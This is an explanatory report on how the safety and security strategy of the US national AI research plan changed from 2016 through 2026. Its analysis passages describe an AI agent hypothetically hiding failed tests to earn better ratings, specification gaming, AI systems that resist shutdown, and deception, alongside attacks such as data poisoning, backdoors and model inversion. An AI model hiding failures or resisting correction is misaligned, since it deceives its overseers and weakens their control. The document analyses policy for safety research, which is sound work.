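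Federal agencies thus filled only some of the gaps implied by the premise. DARPA and NSF funded general methods and shared tools that companies would probably have neglected. But agencies mostly funded subjects that suited their existing missions, such as military vehicles and reliable software, and no agency's mission included the long-term control of self-improving AI.

Public research can also change what companies are willing to fund. ITIF argues that federal money, including DARPA's and NSF's, led to AI advances that drew private investment. Safety research may follow the same course if early public work makes a problem practical enough for companies to take up. Heavy company spending today would then be a reason to move public money to problems that companies still ignore, not evidence that the original money was wasted. Agencies can make that shift only if they know how much they spend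 on each aim.

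## What did the 2019 and 2023 updates change?

The National Science and Technology Council revised the plan in June 2019 and again in May 2023, and both times it kept Strategy 4 under the same title. In 2019 it reprinted the 2016 research text almost unchanged and added an opening passage, mostly about attacks. In 2023 it rewrote the whole strategy. The 2023 text is the first version of Strategy 4 to name existential risk from AI, but it leaves out all four long-term research topics and moves explainability and trust to other strategies.

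### The 2019 update

#### What stayed the same

In the 2019 update, each of the seven original strategies opens with a section headed "2019 Update", followed by the 2016 text. In Strategy 4, the National Science and Technology Council reprinted the four sources of danger, the five research aims and the whole paragraph on value alignment. A line-by-line comparison shows only small changes. The editors removed the box about NASA's anomaly detector and corrected the footnote on AI safety research, in which NITRD had listed Sotala only as "K. S.". They still called DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge a "recent example", although the footnote now linked to DARPA's archive.

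The changes corrected the text but did not update the research agenda. For instance, the sentence on value learning was unchanged, although researchers had since made practical progress with the 2017 backflip experiment.

Readers of the 2019 update could easily mistake text from the 2016 plan for new text. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns on privacy, had submitted comments and followed the update closely. Yet EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019) quotes a sentence about making AI "inherently just, fair, transparent, and accountable" as a point from the 2019 report, although NITRD's task force had written it in 2016.

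#### "The wrong thing"

In the new five-paragraph passage in Strategy 4, the council wrote that researchers now better understood how AI systems can be made to do the wrong thing through adversarial examples, learn the wrong thing through data poisoning, and reveal the wrong thing through model inversion.

The council then admitted that technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive". This was franker than the 2016 text, which called for new methods but did not assess how well existing ones worked.

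All three examples involve an attacker, but systems can also do and learn the wrong thing without one, as with the robot vacuum cleaner whose goal was badly chosen. The council could have used a case like that but chose data poisoning instead. The 2019 strategy mentions goal misspecification only in the reprinted list of dangers.

The council also warned that a larger system inherits the vulnerabilities of its AI components, and that the components have to meet the larger system's standards. One such standard is a very low error rate on large amounts of data. In a network that handles 10 million files a day, a malware filter that wrongly flags one file in 1,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

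The council wanted safety and security considered throughout a system's life, from design and building the data and model, through verification and validation, to deployment, operation and monitoring. It distrusted the phrase "safety by design," which might suggest that only designers need to worry about safety. For example, a hospital that installs a well-designed diagnostic tool and never checks it again could miss a slow decline in accuracy as its patients change.

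#### What the council wanted from researchers

The longest of the new paragraphs begins with safety engineering. Engineers in other fields have learned to allow for misbehaviour by autonomous machines, and the council thought AI developers might borrow their practices. It also expected AI to need new techniques to establish that a system does what it is supposed to do "and no more". That standard is reasonable for a braking system but hard to apply to a chatbot, because its makers want it to handle requests they never thought of.

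In the rest of the paragraph, the council called for systematic research into who might attack a learning system, and for algorithms with "provable robustness guarantees against classes of adversaries". A sidebar lists recent federal work on safety and security, and the three research programmes in it (SAILS, TrojAI and GARD) all deal with attacks.

In the last new paragraph, the council asked for methods that "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI" and for new metrics and benchmarks for "increasingly powerful systems". This is close to scalable oversight, the problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the 2016 task force had left out. If a system's abilities grow faster than people's ability to check its work, existing tests may no longer be adequate.

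The council partly undercut this request by asking for safety metrics defined by "human evaluators' understanding", which were meant to let officials and the public judge the results for themselves. But an evaluator may not understand all of a million-line program, and a metric limited to what the evaluator understands will miss the rest. Methods that scale would have to help evaluators check work they cannot follow unaided, and the council did not ask for research on that.

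### The 2023 rewrite

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) covers Strategy 4 in two pages, under the headings "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". It drops the list of four dangers, along with the citations of AI safety research that had accompanied the strategy since 2016.

The makeup of the writing team may help explain the new emphasis. Ten of its 27 members came from NIST, which develops tests and standards. None came from DARPA or IARPA, whose staff had helped write the 2016 plan and since run several of the main research programmes on AI security.

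#### Safety, security and new harm

The 2016 and 2019 texts use the words "safety" and "security" without defining them. In 2023 the council took definitions from a workshop report by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. In that report, safety means reducing the risk that a system will cause "new harm", and security means monitoring whether the system is still intact.

These definitions usefully separate harm from tampering, but they fit the strategy badly. Model inversion, one of the attacks the council wanted researchers to prevent, can expose a patient's records without changing the model, so a monitor that checks only for tampering would not detect it. Security also includes preventing attacks, which monitoring alone does not do.

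The word "new" causes a similar problem. If a lender's model copies the discrimination of the loan officers it replaced, the harm is arguably not new. Yet the council included bias among the safety and security concerns it wanted more researchers to study.

#### How much testing is enough?

Strategy 4 used to begin with a demand for assurance before widespread use of AI systems. In 2023, the council replaced that sentence with a "fundamental question" about how much testing is sufficient before deploying systems that are non-deterministic, not fully explainable, or both.

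A non-deterministic system can respond differently to the same input, so a single successful test proves little. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one particular question in 1% of attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing that answer at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 attempts for just one question. If nobody can explain why the chatbot gives the dangerous answer, the tester cannot tell which other questions would also produce it.

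Turning the demand into a question was more honest, because in 2016 nobody knew how to provide the assurance the task force wanted. It also weakened the strategy, because officials could no longer cite the old sentence to argue that an untested system was not ready. To answer the question, the council suggested only research on how to set meaningful standards.

#### Formal methods and systems of systems

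Under "Building Safe AI", the council was more specific about engineering and asked for formal methods that "characterize boundaries of behavior", which establish mathematically what a system can and cannot do. Its examples include new programming languages and compilers, formal verification, and neurosymbolic programming, which combines neural networks with ordinary program code. In a car, for instance, a network might detect pedestrians while a short written program decides when to brake. Engineers could then prove properties of the braking rule, although the proof would not help if the network failed to detect someone.

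The council called systems of systems one of the "most pressing challenges" in testing at scale. These are large systems in which AI is one component, or in which many AI and conventional components work together. The whole can fail even when each part passes its own tests. For example, two delivery robots might both be programmed to wait when another robot is in a doorway. Each works alone, but if they meet at a door, both may wait forever.

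Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical, because a system with just 20 components has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The council therefore wanted methods for verifying each component in the setting where it will operate, followed by an evaluation of the whole system. This filled the gap the 2016 task force had left when it changed the meaning of "emergent behaviour".

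The council also added a call for shared tools that would let many more researchers examine the safety of large models, since few organisations can afford the computers needed to run them. The 2016 strategy had not considered access, without which a university team with good ideas for testing the leading models may have no way to try them.

#### Supply chains and red teams

"Securing AI" treats AI security as its own field, alongside AI and cyber security. Its most important addition concerns the supply chain. Developers rely on a small number of shared tools, so an attacker who compromised one of them could reach many products. The council asked for better protection of existing tools and a wider choice of tools.

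It also called for research on red teaming, which it described as trusted partners acting as adversaries, and on mathematical modelling to reduce other risks. Both respond to what the council called the "many-against-one" problem, in which a defender has to stop every attack because only one needs to succeed. If there are 50 independent ways to attack a system and each has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 64%.

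The 2023 update describes attacks less carefully than the 2019 update. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of "training or input data", which merges it with adversarial examples. The two need different defences. A developer can guard against poisoning by checking where the training data came from, but that doesn't protect the trained system from a sticker that someone later puts on a stop sign.

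#### Existential risk

The council gave long-term risks one paragraph at the end of "Building Safe AI". It names three:

- **Existential risk** from artificial general intelligence, developed "through self-modifying AI or other means". The term usually refers to human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, but the council did not define it.
- **Deep entanglement** of AI in all parts of daily life, which could cause large social or environmental problems that nobody can predict.
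- **Specification gaming**, in which a system learns to meet its numerical targets without doing the task they were meant to measure.

The 2023 update introduced the term "specification gaming" to Strategy 4, but Amodei and colleagues had called the same behaviour reward hacking in 2016. They had listed it among the problems researchers could already study by experiment, so the council was wrong to class it only as a long-term risk. The 2016 and 2019 texts had listed a badly chosen goal as one of four general dangers facing AI systems. An official who read only the 2023 version might reasonably conclude that work on the problem could wait.

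The paragraph cites no source for these risks. Four of the strategy's seven endnotes cite the same 2020 workshop report on AI and cyber security. The plan's executive summary omits the long-term risks and describes Strategy 4 as research on testing, validating and verifying AI systems and on protecting them from cyber security and data vulnerabilities.

#### The return of "safety by design"

In 2019 the council criticised the phrase "safety by design". In 2023, without explaining why it had changed its view, it wrote that "Safety by Design" must be an important part of federal AI research, particularly because more people without technical training were using AI models.

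The disagreement is mostly about the slogan. Both texts list nearly the same stages, from initial design to monitoring, and both call for safety at every stage. The 2019 objection was still a good one, because an agency that took the slogan literally might fund safer training methods and neglect attacks that users discover after release.

### Where the five aims went

The table compares each aim of the 2016 strategy with the two updates. It lists the four topics under long-term safety separately.

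| 2016 aim | 2019 update | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Kept | Moved to Strategies 1 and 3 |
| Trust | Kept, with more on trustworthy systems | Moved mainly to Strategy 2 |
| Verification and validation | Expanded to cover the whole life cycle and methods that scale | Expanded on formal methods and systems of systems, but self-diagnosis and self-repair dropped |
| Security against attack | Expanded more than any other aim | Expanded to cover supply chains and red teaming |
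| Long-term safety: self-monitoring | Kept | Dropped, though general monitoring remains |
| Long-term safety: confinement | Kept, with a new mention of "containment" | Dropped |
| Long-term safety: value learning | Kept | Dropped |
| Long-term safety: goals that survive rewriting | Kept | Dropped |

**Explainability** moved to Strategies 1 and 3. In Strategy 1, on long-term investment, the National Science and Technology Council asked for techniques to explain and interpret the outputs of large general-purpose models. In Strategy 3, on ethics, it treated explanation partly as a communication problem. People tend to overestimate how well others understand them, so an engineer may think an explanation is clear when a patient cannot follow it. Treating explanation this way corrected a weakness of the 2016 text, which asked for systems that explain their results but offered no test of whether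 users understood.

In Strategy 3, the council used "interpretability" to mean users' ability to make sense of a system's behaviour in context, which is not how researchers usually use the word. An agency following that definition could fund a study of how patients read explanations and report it as interpretability research, while another agency used the same word for studying the internal workings of neural networks. Strategy 4 still mentions trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy, but only in a list of open questions about security.

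**Trust** moved to Strategy 2, on cooperation between people and AI. The council dropped the five properties of trusted systems, including the odd requirement that users accept a system's outputs, and asked instead for "appropriately calibrated trust". This resembles the "appropriate trust" that DARPA's explainability programme had tried to measure. NITRD's task force had also already warned against both "undertrust" and "overtrust" in the 2016 plan's Strategy 2. The council acknowledged that keeping a person involved in decisions can make a system look safer without reliably catching errors.

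**Value alignment** remained in Strategy 3 only as "values-aligned" design, in which the council wanted designers to balance several values, such as privacy and fairness, rather than consider them one at a time. That helps designers choose what a system should do, but it does not replace research on whether the system has adopted the goals they chose, which was the purpose of self-monitoring in the old Strategy 4. The closest thing to value learning is in Strategy 2, where the council wanted machines to anticipate the intentions of their human teammates. "Securing AI" also includes "metrics for goal alignment" in the same list of open questions as the trade-off with accuracy, but does not explain what researchers should measure.

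In 2019 the council wanted methods for the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment" of AI. The 2023 update replaced containment with monitoring. Containment is supposed to stop a system from reaching a computer it should not touch, while monitoring can let evaluators detect that it has reached one.

Moving explainability and trust makes sense because both depend heavily on the people who use a system. However, the move could make an agency's reported safety research fall without any change in its work. If the agency classified its projects by strategy, it would have counted a study of explanations under Strategy 4 in 2022 and under Strategy 3 in 2024.

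### What the public asked for

#### The comments of 2018

NITRD (2018) took comments on the first update from 26 September to 26 October 2018 and posted 46 responses. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body, later summarised most of the responses in *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020). It lists nine leading themes, including public-private cooperation, biased data, ethics, the workforce and the removal of government obstacles. Safety and security are not among the nine.

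Several respondents did raise safety, according to NSCAI:

- OpenAI wanted the government to give priority to investment in AI safety research.
- EPIC wanted an obligation to shut down any AI system that people can no longer control.
- The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, wanted more work on dependability and a system of evidence to demonstrate it.
- ISACA, a professional association for information technology auditors, wanted a "control framework" for testing resistance to attack.
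- IBM wanted benchmarks for security and a better understanding of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had more than 3,000 members, made the most detailed comments on Strategy 4 that can be compared with the update. It wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" (AAAI, 2018). It argued that the discipline could learn from other kinds of engineering, because losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other "autonomous or semi-autonomous" system. The council used the same phrase in 2019 when it suggested borrowing from safety engineering, but it did not accept the whole argument, since it added that AI has problems of its own.

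AAAI also worried that AI systems can make decisions faster, and in greater numbers, than people can monitor, as had already happened in automated trading. It wanted the government to consider limiting their use in some settings. The council did not take this up, and such limits would have been outside a plan that covers only research.

AAAI also suggested that AI could monitor other AI systems for dangerous behaviour and shut them down safely. The same excuse does not work here, because this is a research topic. EPIC's comment suggested something similar. The 2016 strategy had left out research on systems that do not resist being switched off, and the council had a good opportunity to add it in 2019.

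The National Science and Technology Council went against AAAI's advice on superintelligence, or at least ignored it. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about the idea and that false perceptions of threat should not hold back research. The council nevertheless reprinted the 2016 paragraph on self-improving software, which was the easy choice given the other comments. Its covering letter reported that nobody had called for the removal of any strategy, and the council summed up the comments as affirming every part of the 2016 plan while asking for more attention to trustworthy AI.

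The new passage in the 2019 text mentions both "control frameworks" and benchmarks, as ISACA and IBM had wanted, which suggests that the writers read the comments. But these ideas were common at the time, and the council did not credit suggestions to particular respondents, so the writers may have reached them independently.

#### The comments of 2022

By the 2023 update, interest in safety had grown. The council received more than 60 responses to its February 2022 request, and most referred to ethics or to safety and security. It counted the two subjects together, so the number that dealt with safety alone is unknown.

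CSET (2022) made 15 recommendations, and the 2023 text covers some of them:

| CSET's request | In the 2023 update? |
|---|---|
| Tools to help users calibrate their trust | Yes, as research on calibrated trust in Strategy 2 |
| Research on the AI supply chain | Partly, for development tools but not for shared data and models |
| Red teaming | Yes |
| Research on realistic attacks | Not as a separate priority |
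| Standards for rating how serious a vulnerability is | Not in Strategy 4 |
| Standards for judging when an AI system is mature enough to use | Not in Strategy 4 |
| Progress on alignment before any attempt at human-like general AI | No |

The council left out much of CSET's detail on the supply chain, for example. CSET wanted to know how a flaw in a widely used dataset or model spreads to the products that developers build on it. It suggested that AI models might need a "software bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a product. If someone found a backdoor in a popular model, a hospital with such a list could check within minutes whether its software was affected. The council mentioned only the risk that attackers might compromise development tools, and it cited the 2020 workshop report for this, so the idea may not have come from CSET.

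CSET's most far-reaching recommendation concerned Strategy 1, which in the 2019 update called for research on both general-purpose and "human-like" AI. CSET thought such systems were probably decades away, but wanted the government to treat goal specification and alignment as "strong prerequisites" for any project with a realistic chance of producing one. It also noted that large language models had made it harder to distinguish narrow systems from general-purpose ones.

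The council accepted the point about language models and added a passage on them, with GPT-4 as an example. It also dropped the separate heading on human-like AI. But it kept the pursuit of general-purpose AI as a federal aim and did not make it conditional on progress in alignment, so Strategy 1 of the 2023 update encourages agencies to move towards "the vision of general-purpose AI", while Strategy 4 warns of existential risk from artificial general intelligence. The terms may not mean quite the same thing, but the council did not explain how the two passages fit together, which an official at an agency that funds both kinds of research would want to know.

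The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wanted safety research to be forward-looking. Its *RFI Response* (2022) argues that harm could become more frequent as more people use AI, and more severe as AI spreads to crucial sectors such as agriculture. Some safety methods may keep working as systems advance, while others will need replacing. The institute also saw an economic benefit, since people could use safer systems in more sensitive settings.

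The 2023 text includes similar ideas. The council warned that uncertainty about safety would slow the adoption of AI, and its paragraph on entanglement resembles the institute's concern about crucial sectors. But the council weakened its position on keeping pace with the technology. In 2019 it wanted methods that scale with AI's *capability* and complexity, whereas in 2023 it wanted solutions that scale with larger and more complex datasets and models. This is weaker because developers can give a model dangerous new abilities through better training without making it larger.

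The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also asked "to whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" A shopping assistant may recommend the most profitable product if it is aligned with the shop, or a cheaper one if it is aligned with the customer. The council's interest in balancing several values partly addresses this question, but the council did not ask whose values should take priority when they conflict.

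### Wider or vaguer?

The 2023 update arguably made Strategy 4 broader and better. It covers interactions between systems, supply chains and access to large models, which the 2016 task force had neglected. It also describes the long-term danger more accurately. The old text covered only software that rewrites itself. The 2023 text adds "or other means", which allows for systems that become dangerous in another way, such as when a company trains a very capable model with a bad goal.

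Supporters of the rewrite can add that making the four old topics federal priorities had achieved little, especially for the topic of goals that persist when an AI system modifies itself. A plan without such a list leaves researchers free to try newer ideas.

The 2023 rewrite is most open to criticism on long-term safety. The 2016 paragraph on the subject and its 2023 replacement are each about 90 words long. More than half of the 2016 paragraph describes research that an agency could fund, whereas the 2023 paragraph describes risks and ends with the statement that they "need additional research". A programme director who wanted to fund work on existential risk would learn from it that the government considered the subject legitimate, but not what to put in a call for proposals.

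Agencies can fill in such details themselves, as NSF did the same year in its call for research on safe learning systems. But NSF already had experience with verification and a community of researchers to draw on. Alignment was newer to federal agencies and had no programme of comparable size, so guidance from the council would have been more useful there.

The council could also have combined breadth with detail by dropping only the topic that had aged worst, proofs about self-modifying systems, and keeping the other three. The known faults of training on human feedback would have made a good research agenda for value learning. Confinement was also becoming more relevant, as AI systems' later attacks on real computer systems showed.

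The 2023 update improved the strategy on engineering and security but weakened it on alignment. The council recognised a much larger danger there, yet removed the only specific research it had ever proposed in response.

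## Did the strategy survive changes of administration?

The first Trump administration kept Strategy 4, and in 2020 Congress required a national AI research plan by law. In April 2025 the second Trump administration set out to rewrite the plan, but there is no sign that it had published a new one by early December 2026. No President has withdrawn the 2023 update, but the White House now guides research mainly through other documents. Some of these still call for research on how models work, on testing and on security against attack, but none of the documents calls for value alignment by name.

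### Why the first Trump administration kept it

Donald Trump took office three months after the 2016 plan came out. His administration could have dropped the plan without repealing anything, because it had no force in law. The plan was just as easy to keep, because it did not regulate companies or commit anyone to spend money, and its focus on research that companies neglect suited an administration that wanted to leave commercial development to industry. Lynne Parker, who had co-chaired the task force, also provided some continuity when she joined OSTP in 2018 to work on AI policy.

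On 11 February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the plan, an executive order binds federal agencies, although it cannot give them money. The order directed agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority, as far as their missions allowed, and to report their AI spending through NITRD. It also directed NIST to plan the government's work on technical standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy AI.

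The order therefore gave AI research in general more weight than the plan could, but it did not require agencies to fund any of Strategy 4's five aims. An agency could have complied by spending more on faster image recognition. The 2019 update, released four months later, set out the research subjects, and work on it had begun before the order.

### The duty to have a plan

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 made a strategic plan for AI a legal requirement. It gave an interagency committee two years to produce the plan and requires updates at least every three years. The Act became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a hearing with OSTP's director.

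The plan must contain goals, priorities and metrics for several kinds of work, including research on safety and security. The clause on safety also covers ethics, law, the environment, bias and other social issues. In another part of the Act, Congress told NIST to define the elements of trustworthy AI, such as explainability, security, robustness, verification, validation and interpretability. These elements cover most of Strategy 4, but neither list includes value alignment.

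The Act requires a plan, but it does not require the plan to keep Strategy 4. A committee could meet the safety requirement with a short passage about protecting AI systems from hackers. The Act sets no penalty for a late plan. The first was due in January 2023 and came out that May, with no visible consequences. Counting three years from then, the next update was due in May 2026.

### The Biden order and its revocation

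President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the 2023 update. The order is best known for its requirements for developers of the largest models, but it also directed NSF to fund at least four new AI research institutes and start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models that few universities can afford. NSF launched the pilot in 2024, with safe, secure and trustworthy AI among its first priority subjects. The order also directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI systems.

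Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This cancelled Biden's instructions but did not affect the 2020 Act, the agencies' legal powers to fund research, or the 2023 update, which predated the order. The pilot continued under Trump, and the Wilson Center reports that the resource has supported more than 600 research teams.

The revocation mattered more for how officials could justify their budgets. In 2024 an NSF official who wanted money for safety research could cite a presidential order with "safe" in its title. A year later the new administration had revoked that order and was describing it as a step towards burdensome regulation.

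### The request to rewrite the plan

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan. The research plan was to follow the same policy. On 29 April, in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), NITRD asked the public how the 2023 update "can be rewritten". The new plan would cover the next three to five years and focus particularly on "areas that industry is unlikely to address", the same phrase the 2016 task force had used. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, had been a senior technology official in Trump's first administration, which kept Strategy 4 in 2019.

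The notice lists twelve examples of possible priorities. They include new algorithms and hardware, AI for scientific discovery, national security, robots and other AI agents, and education for workers. Two are close to Strategy 4:

- AI systems capable of "reasoning, adaptability, and robustness in dynamic environments"
- research into standards, security and reliability

The notice does not mention safety, explainability, trust or value alignment. NITRD said that many other areas could be relevant, so it had not ruled these subjects out, but anyone who wanted them in the new plan would have to argue for including them.

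Even a list of examples can be useful to an agency. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, NSF pointed out that the notice, which was only a request for comments, mentions support for research infrastructure. NSF would presumably cite a finished plan in the same way, which is one reason the plan's wording matters even though it binds nobody.

#### What respondents wanted

NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* contains 333 responses, several times as many as either earlier request received. NITRD posted them on 11 June 2025, less than two weeks after the deadline.

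Partnership on AI (2025), a non-profit with nearly 130 partners from industry, universities, the media and civil society, wanted to keep all nine strategies of the 2023 update. It argued that the three earlier plans reflected bipartisan agreement. Under Strategy 4, it asked for research on AI agents, because the tests developers use for chatbots do not properly measure an agent's reliability or cost. A user may notice if a chatbot gives the wrong date for a flight, but an agent might book the flight before anyone checks.

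Partnership on AI also gave reasons to expect companies to test too little. Shareholders press them to release products quickly, and start-ups may lack the staff to test thoroughly. This argument differs from the 2016 plan's argument about public goods, because even a company that would keep all the benefits of a test might skip it if the delay would cost too much.

Other respondents gave priority to different kinds of safety research:

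- The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, wanted ambitious projects on robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. CNAS's *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025) puts American companies' AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion, but argues that commercial incentives still leave some research short of money.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, warned that AI systems may become deceptive or misaligned as they grow more autonomous. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* proposes research on assessing models, securing supply chains, monitoring adversaries' AI and managing groups of AI agents.
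- The Center for Health Security (2025) wanted investment in AI for biosecurity, for example to detect outbreaks sooner.
- The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported the AI Safety Institute, according to R Street, a think tank that itself wanted research on open-source AI.

Most of these organisations already worked on AI policy or security, so their views are weak evidence of what the other responses said. But the worry about advanced AI had changed since 2016, from the task force's concern about software that rewrites itself to these respondents' concern about agents that act on their own. Even the institute that warned of misaligned systems did not name value alignment among its four research goals.

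CNAS made the best case for starting early, arguing that research which assumes rapid progress is especially valuable because it helps most in the situations where AI has the largest effects. For example, an agency might have to choose between studying today's chatbots and studying agents that work unsupervised for a month. The study of agents will be largely wasted if progress stalls, but if progress continues, it will be ready when people need it, while the chatbot study will soon be out of date.

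### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, mostly concerns faster innovation, data centres and exports, but it also has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". The 2016 task force's main example was a doctor who must justify a diagnosis, whereas the 2025 section focuses mainly on military use.

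The section recommends three actions:

1. DARPA should lead a technology programme on all three subjects, with NSF and CAISI, the testing centre at NIST.
2. The new national research plan should give priority to fundamental advances in them.
3. Several departments should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

DARPA's AI Forge appears to be the programme in the first recommendation. The Action Plan also has a separate section on evaluation. The table compares these items with the five aims of 2016.

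| 2016 aim | Closest item in the Action Plan | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Research on interpretability | Explanations that users such as doctors can understand |
| Trust | Steps to overcome distrust that slows the adoption of AI | Research on users who trust AI too much |
| Verification and validation | Evaluation guidelines, testbeds and a science of measurement | Mathematical proof that a system is safe |
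| Security against attack | Research on adversarial robustness | Nothing major |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | Research on control | Self-monitoring, value learning and goals that survive rewriting |

The Action Plan goes further than the 2016 plan on control, which the House Science Committee defines as keeping AI systems under human control. Russell and colleagues had wanted research on this in 2016, but the task force left it out.

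But control cannot fully replace value alignment. Suppose a company's AI agent writes software and has learned to hide failed tests because it gets better ratings that way. Control lets people stop and correct the agent, but only after someone notices the hidden failures. An agent with aligned values would report them in the first place. This difference matters more as such agents do more work without supervision.

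Interpretability research may reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, which is a good reason to fund it. But giving a system a good goal is a different problem, and the Action Plan has no research item on it. The plan uses the word "alignment" in a different sense in its section on free speech, where it recommends that CAISI check Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

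### The missing research plan

The Action Plan refers to the new research plan as "forthcoming". In January 2026 the House Science Committee still described the plan as a recommendation, and the only step it reported was the April 2025 request for comments.

The Next Web's August article *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* mentions "the AI plan OSTP still owes". This refers to an AI strategy that OSTP and the National Security Council are to coordinate, one of the more detailed strategies for individual technologies that the White House had promised in a new security strategy. It is separate from the research plan that the 2020 Act requires, so the article is not evidence that the research plan was close.

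The research plan does not seem to have come out since then. On 4 December 2026, the White House page of OSTP announcements listed items from May to 29 October, but not the plan. The plan does not seem to have appeared under another name either, as the page listed no research plan for "super intelligence", the new official term that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced in September.

If the next update was due in May 2026, it was more than six months late by December. The delay is surprising, because a plan is only a document. The Wilson Center examined the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026 and sorted them by progress:

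| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The Wilson Center found the most progress on recommendations that a department could meet by issuing a document, and the least on those that needed construction, money from Congress or agreements with others. The research plan is a document, so it should have been one of the easier items. OSTP also had time to produce other large documents, including a report on the future of American science in July and the security strategy in August. The most likely explanation is that the White House no longer sees a separate AI research plan as urgent, perhaps because the Action Plan and the yearly budget guidance already serve much of the same purpose.

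Congress could apply more pressure. The House Science Committee held its January hearing partly to prepare for renewing the 2020 Act. A new version could make safety research a separate part of the plan or require OSTP to publicly explain a missed deadline.

### Do the aims still steer agencies?

Without a new plan, the yearly research priorities memo from OSTP and OMB is the best evidence of what the White House wants from research agencies. This budget guidance influences spending more directly than the 2016 plan did.

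AI and quantum computing led the research priorities in the fiscal 2027 memo, as Axios reported in *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In the memo, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) asked for fundamental research on "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and on robustness against attack, as well as better ways to measure reliability and accuracy. Steerability, or how well people can direct a system's behaviour, is the closest any of these documents comes to value alignment. The memo was more useful to a programme director who wanted to fund safety research than anything the White House had issued since the 2023 update.

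It did not guarantee any money, though, and the budget request for the same year proposed deep cuts to NSF and NIST.

Kratsios and Vought (2026) dropped these items from the fiscal 2028 memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, dated 21 July 2026. They treated AI mainly as a tool for other sciences. Their central AI priority was the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Agencies were to build AI models for particular sciences, prepare data for them and connect them to automated laboratories. A few phrases in the memo have some bearing on safety, such as a call for robots capable of "reliable operation in real-world environments", but Kratsios and Vought did not ask for research on interpretability, control or robustness against attack.

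Kratsios and Vought justified the change with the argument that once supported Strategy 4. They told agencies to prioritise work that industry is unlikely to do by itself, and to avoid crowding areas of AI research that already have plenty of private funding. This is reasonable for some safety research, since Anthropic and OpenAI will study their own models whether or not NSF does. But the argument also supports public funding for tests that outsiders can check and for theories of stable goals, and the memo includes neither.

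The memo asks agencies to draw up "gap maps" that compare the research they fund with the problems that remain unsolved. An accurate gap map of AI would probably include value alignment. The largest research agencies also had 90 days to tell the White House how they would carry out the memo's advice on running their programmes, including the gap maps. The White House never set agencies a deadline for Strategy 4.

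The strategy's aims are in a stronger position in national security. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), issued in August, gives agencies guidance on security research to accompany the memo. Its appendix of critical technologies lists twelve fields under AI and autonomy, by The Next Web's count, including "interpretability and control", "adversarial robustness and AI security", and machine learning that protects privacy. IARPA's SAILS programme also focused on privacy-protecting machine learning.

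This list gives interpretability only weak priority. Its twelve fields also include swarms, foundation models and autonomous command and control, and the White House did not rank them or attach money to them. Still, a DARPA official who wants to fund interpretability research can cite both the list and the Action Plan. An NSF official can also cite the Action Plan, but has to prepare the fiscal 2028 budget under a memo that omits the subject.

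The memos change every year, so interpretability could return in the next one. For now, the shift favours military research over general methods that anyone can use, such as those NSF funded through its programme on safe learning systems. DARPA can also fund general methods, but it has to look for military uses first, and its job is not to help hospitals find out whether their diagnostic software is safe.
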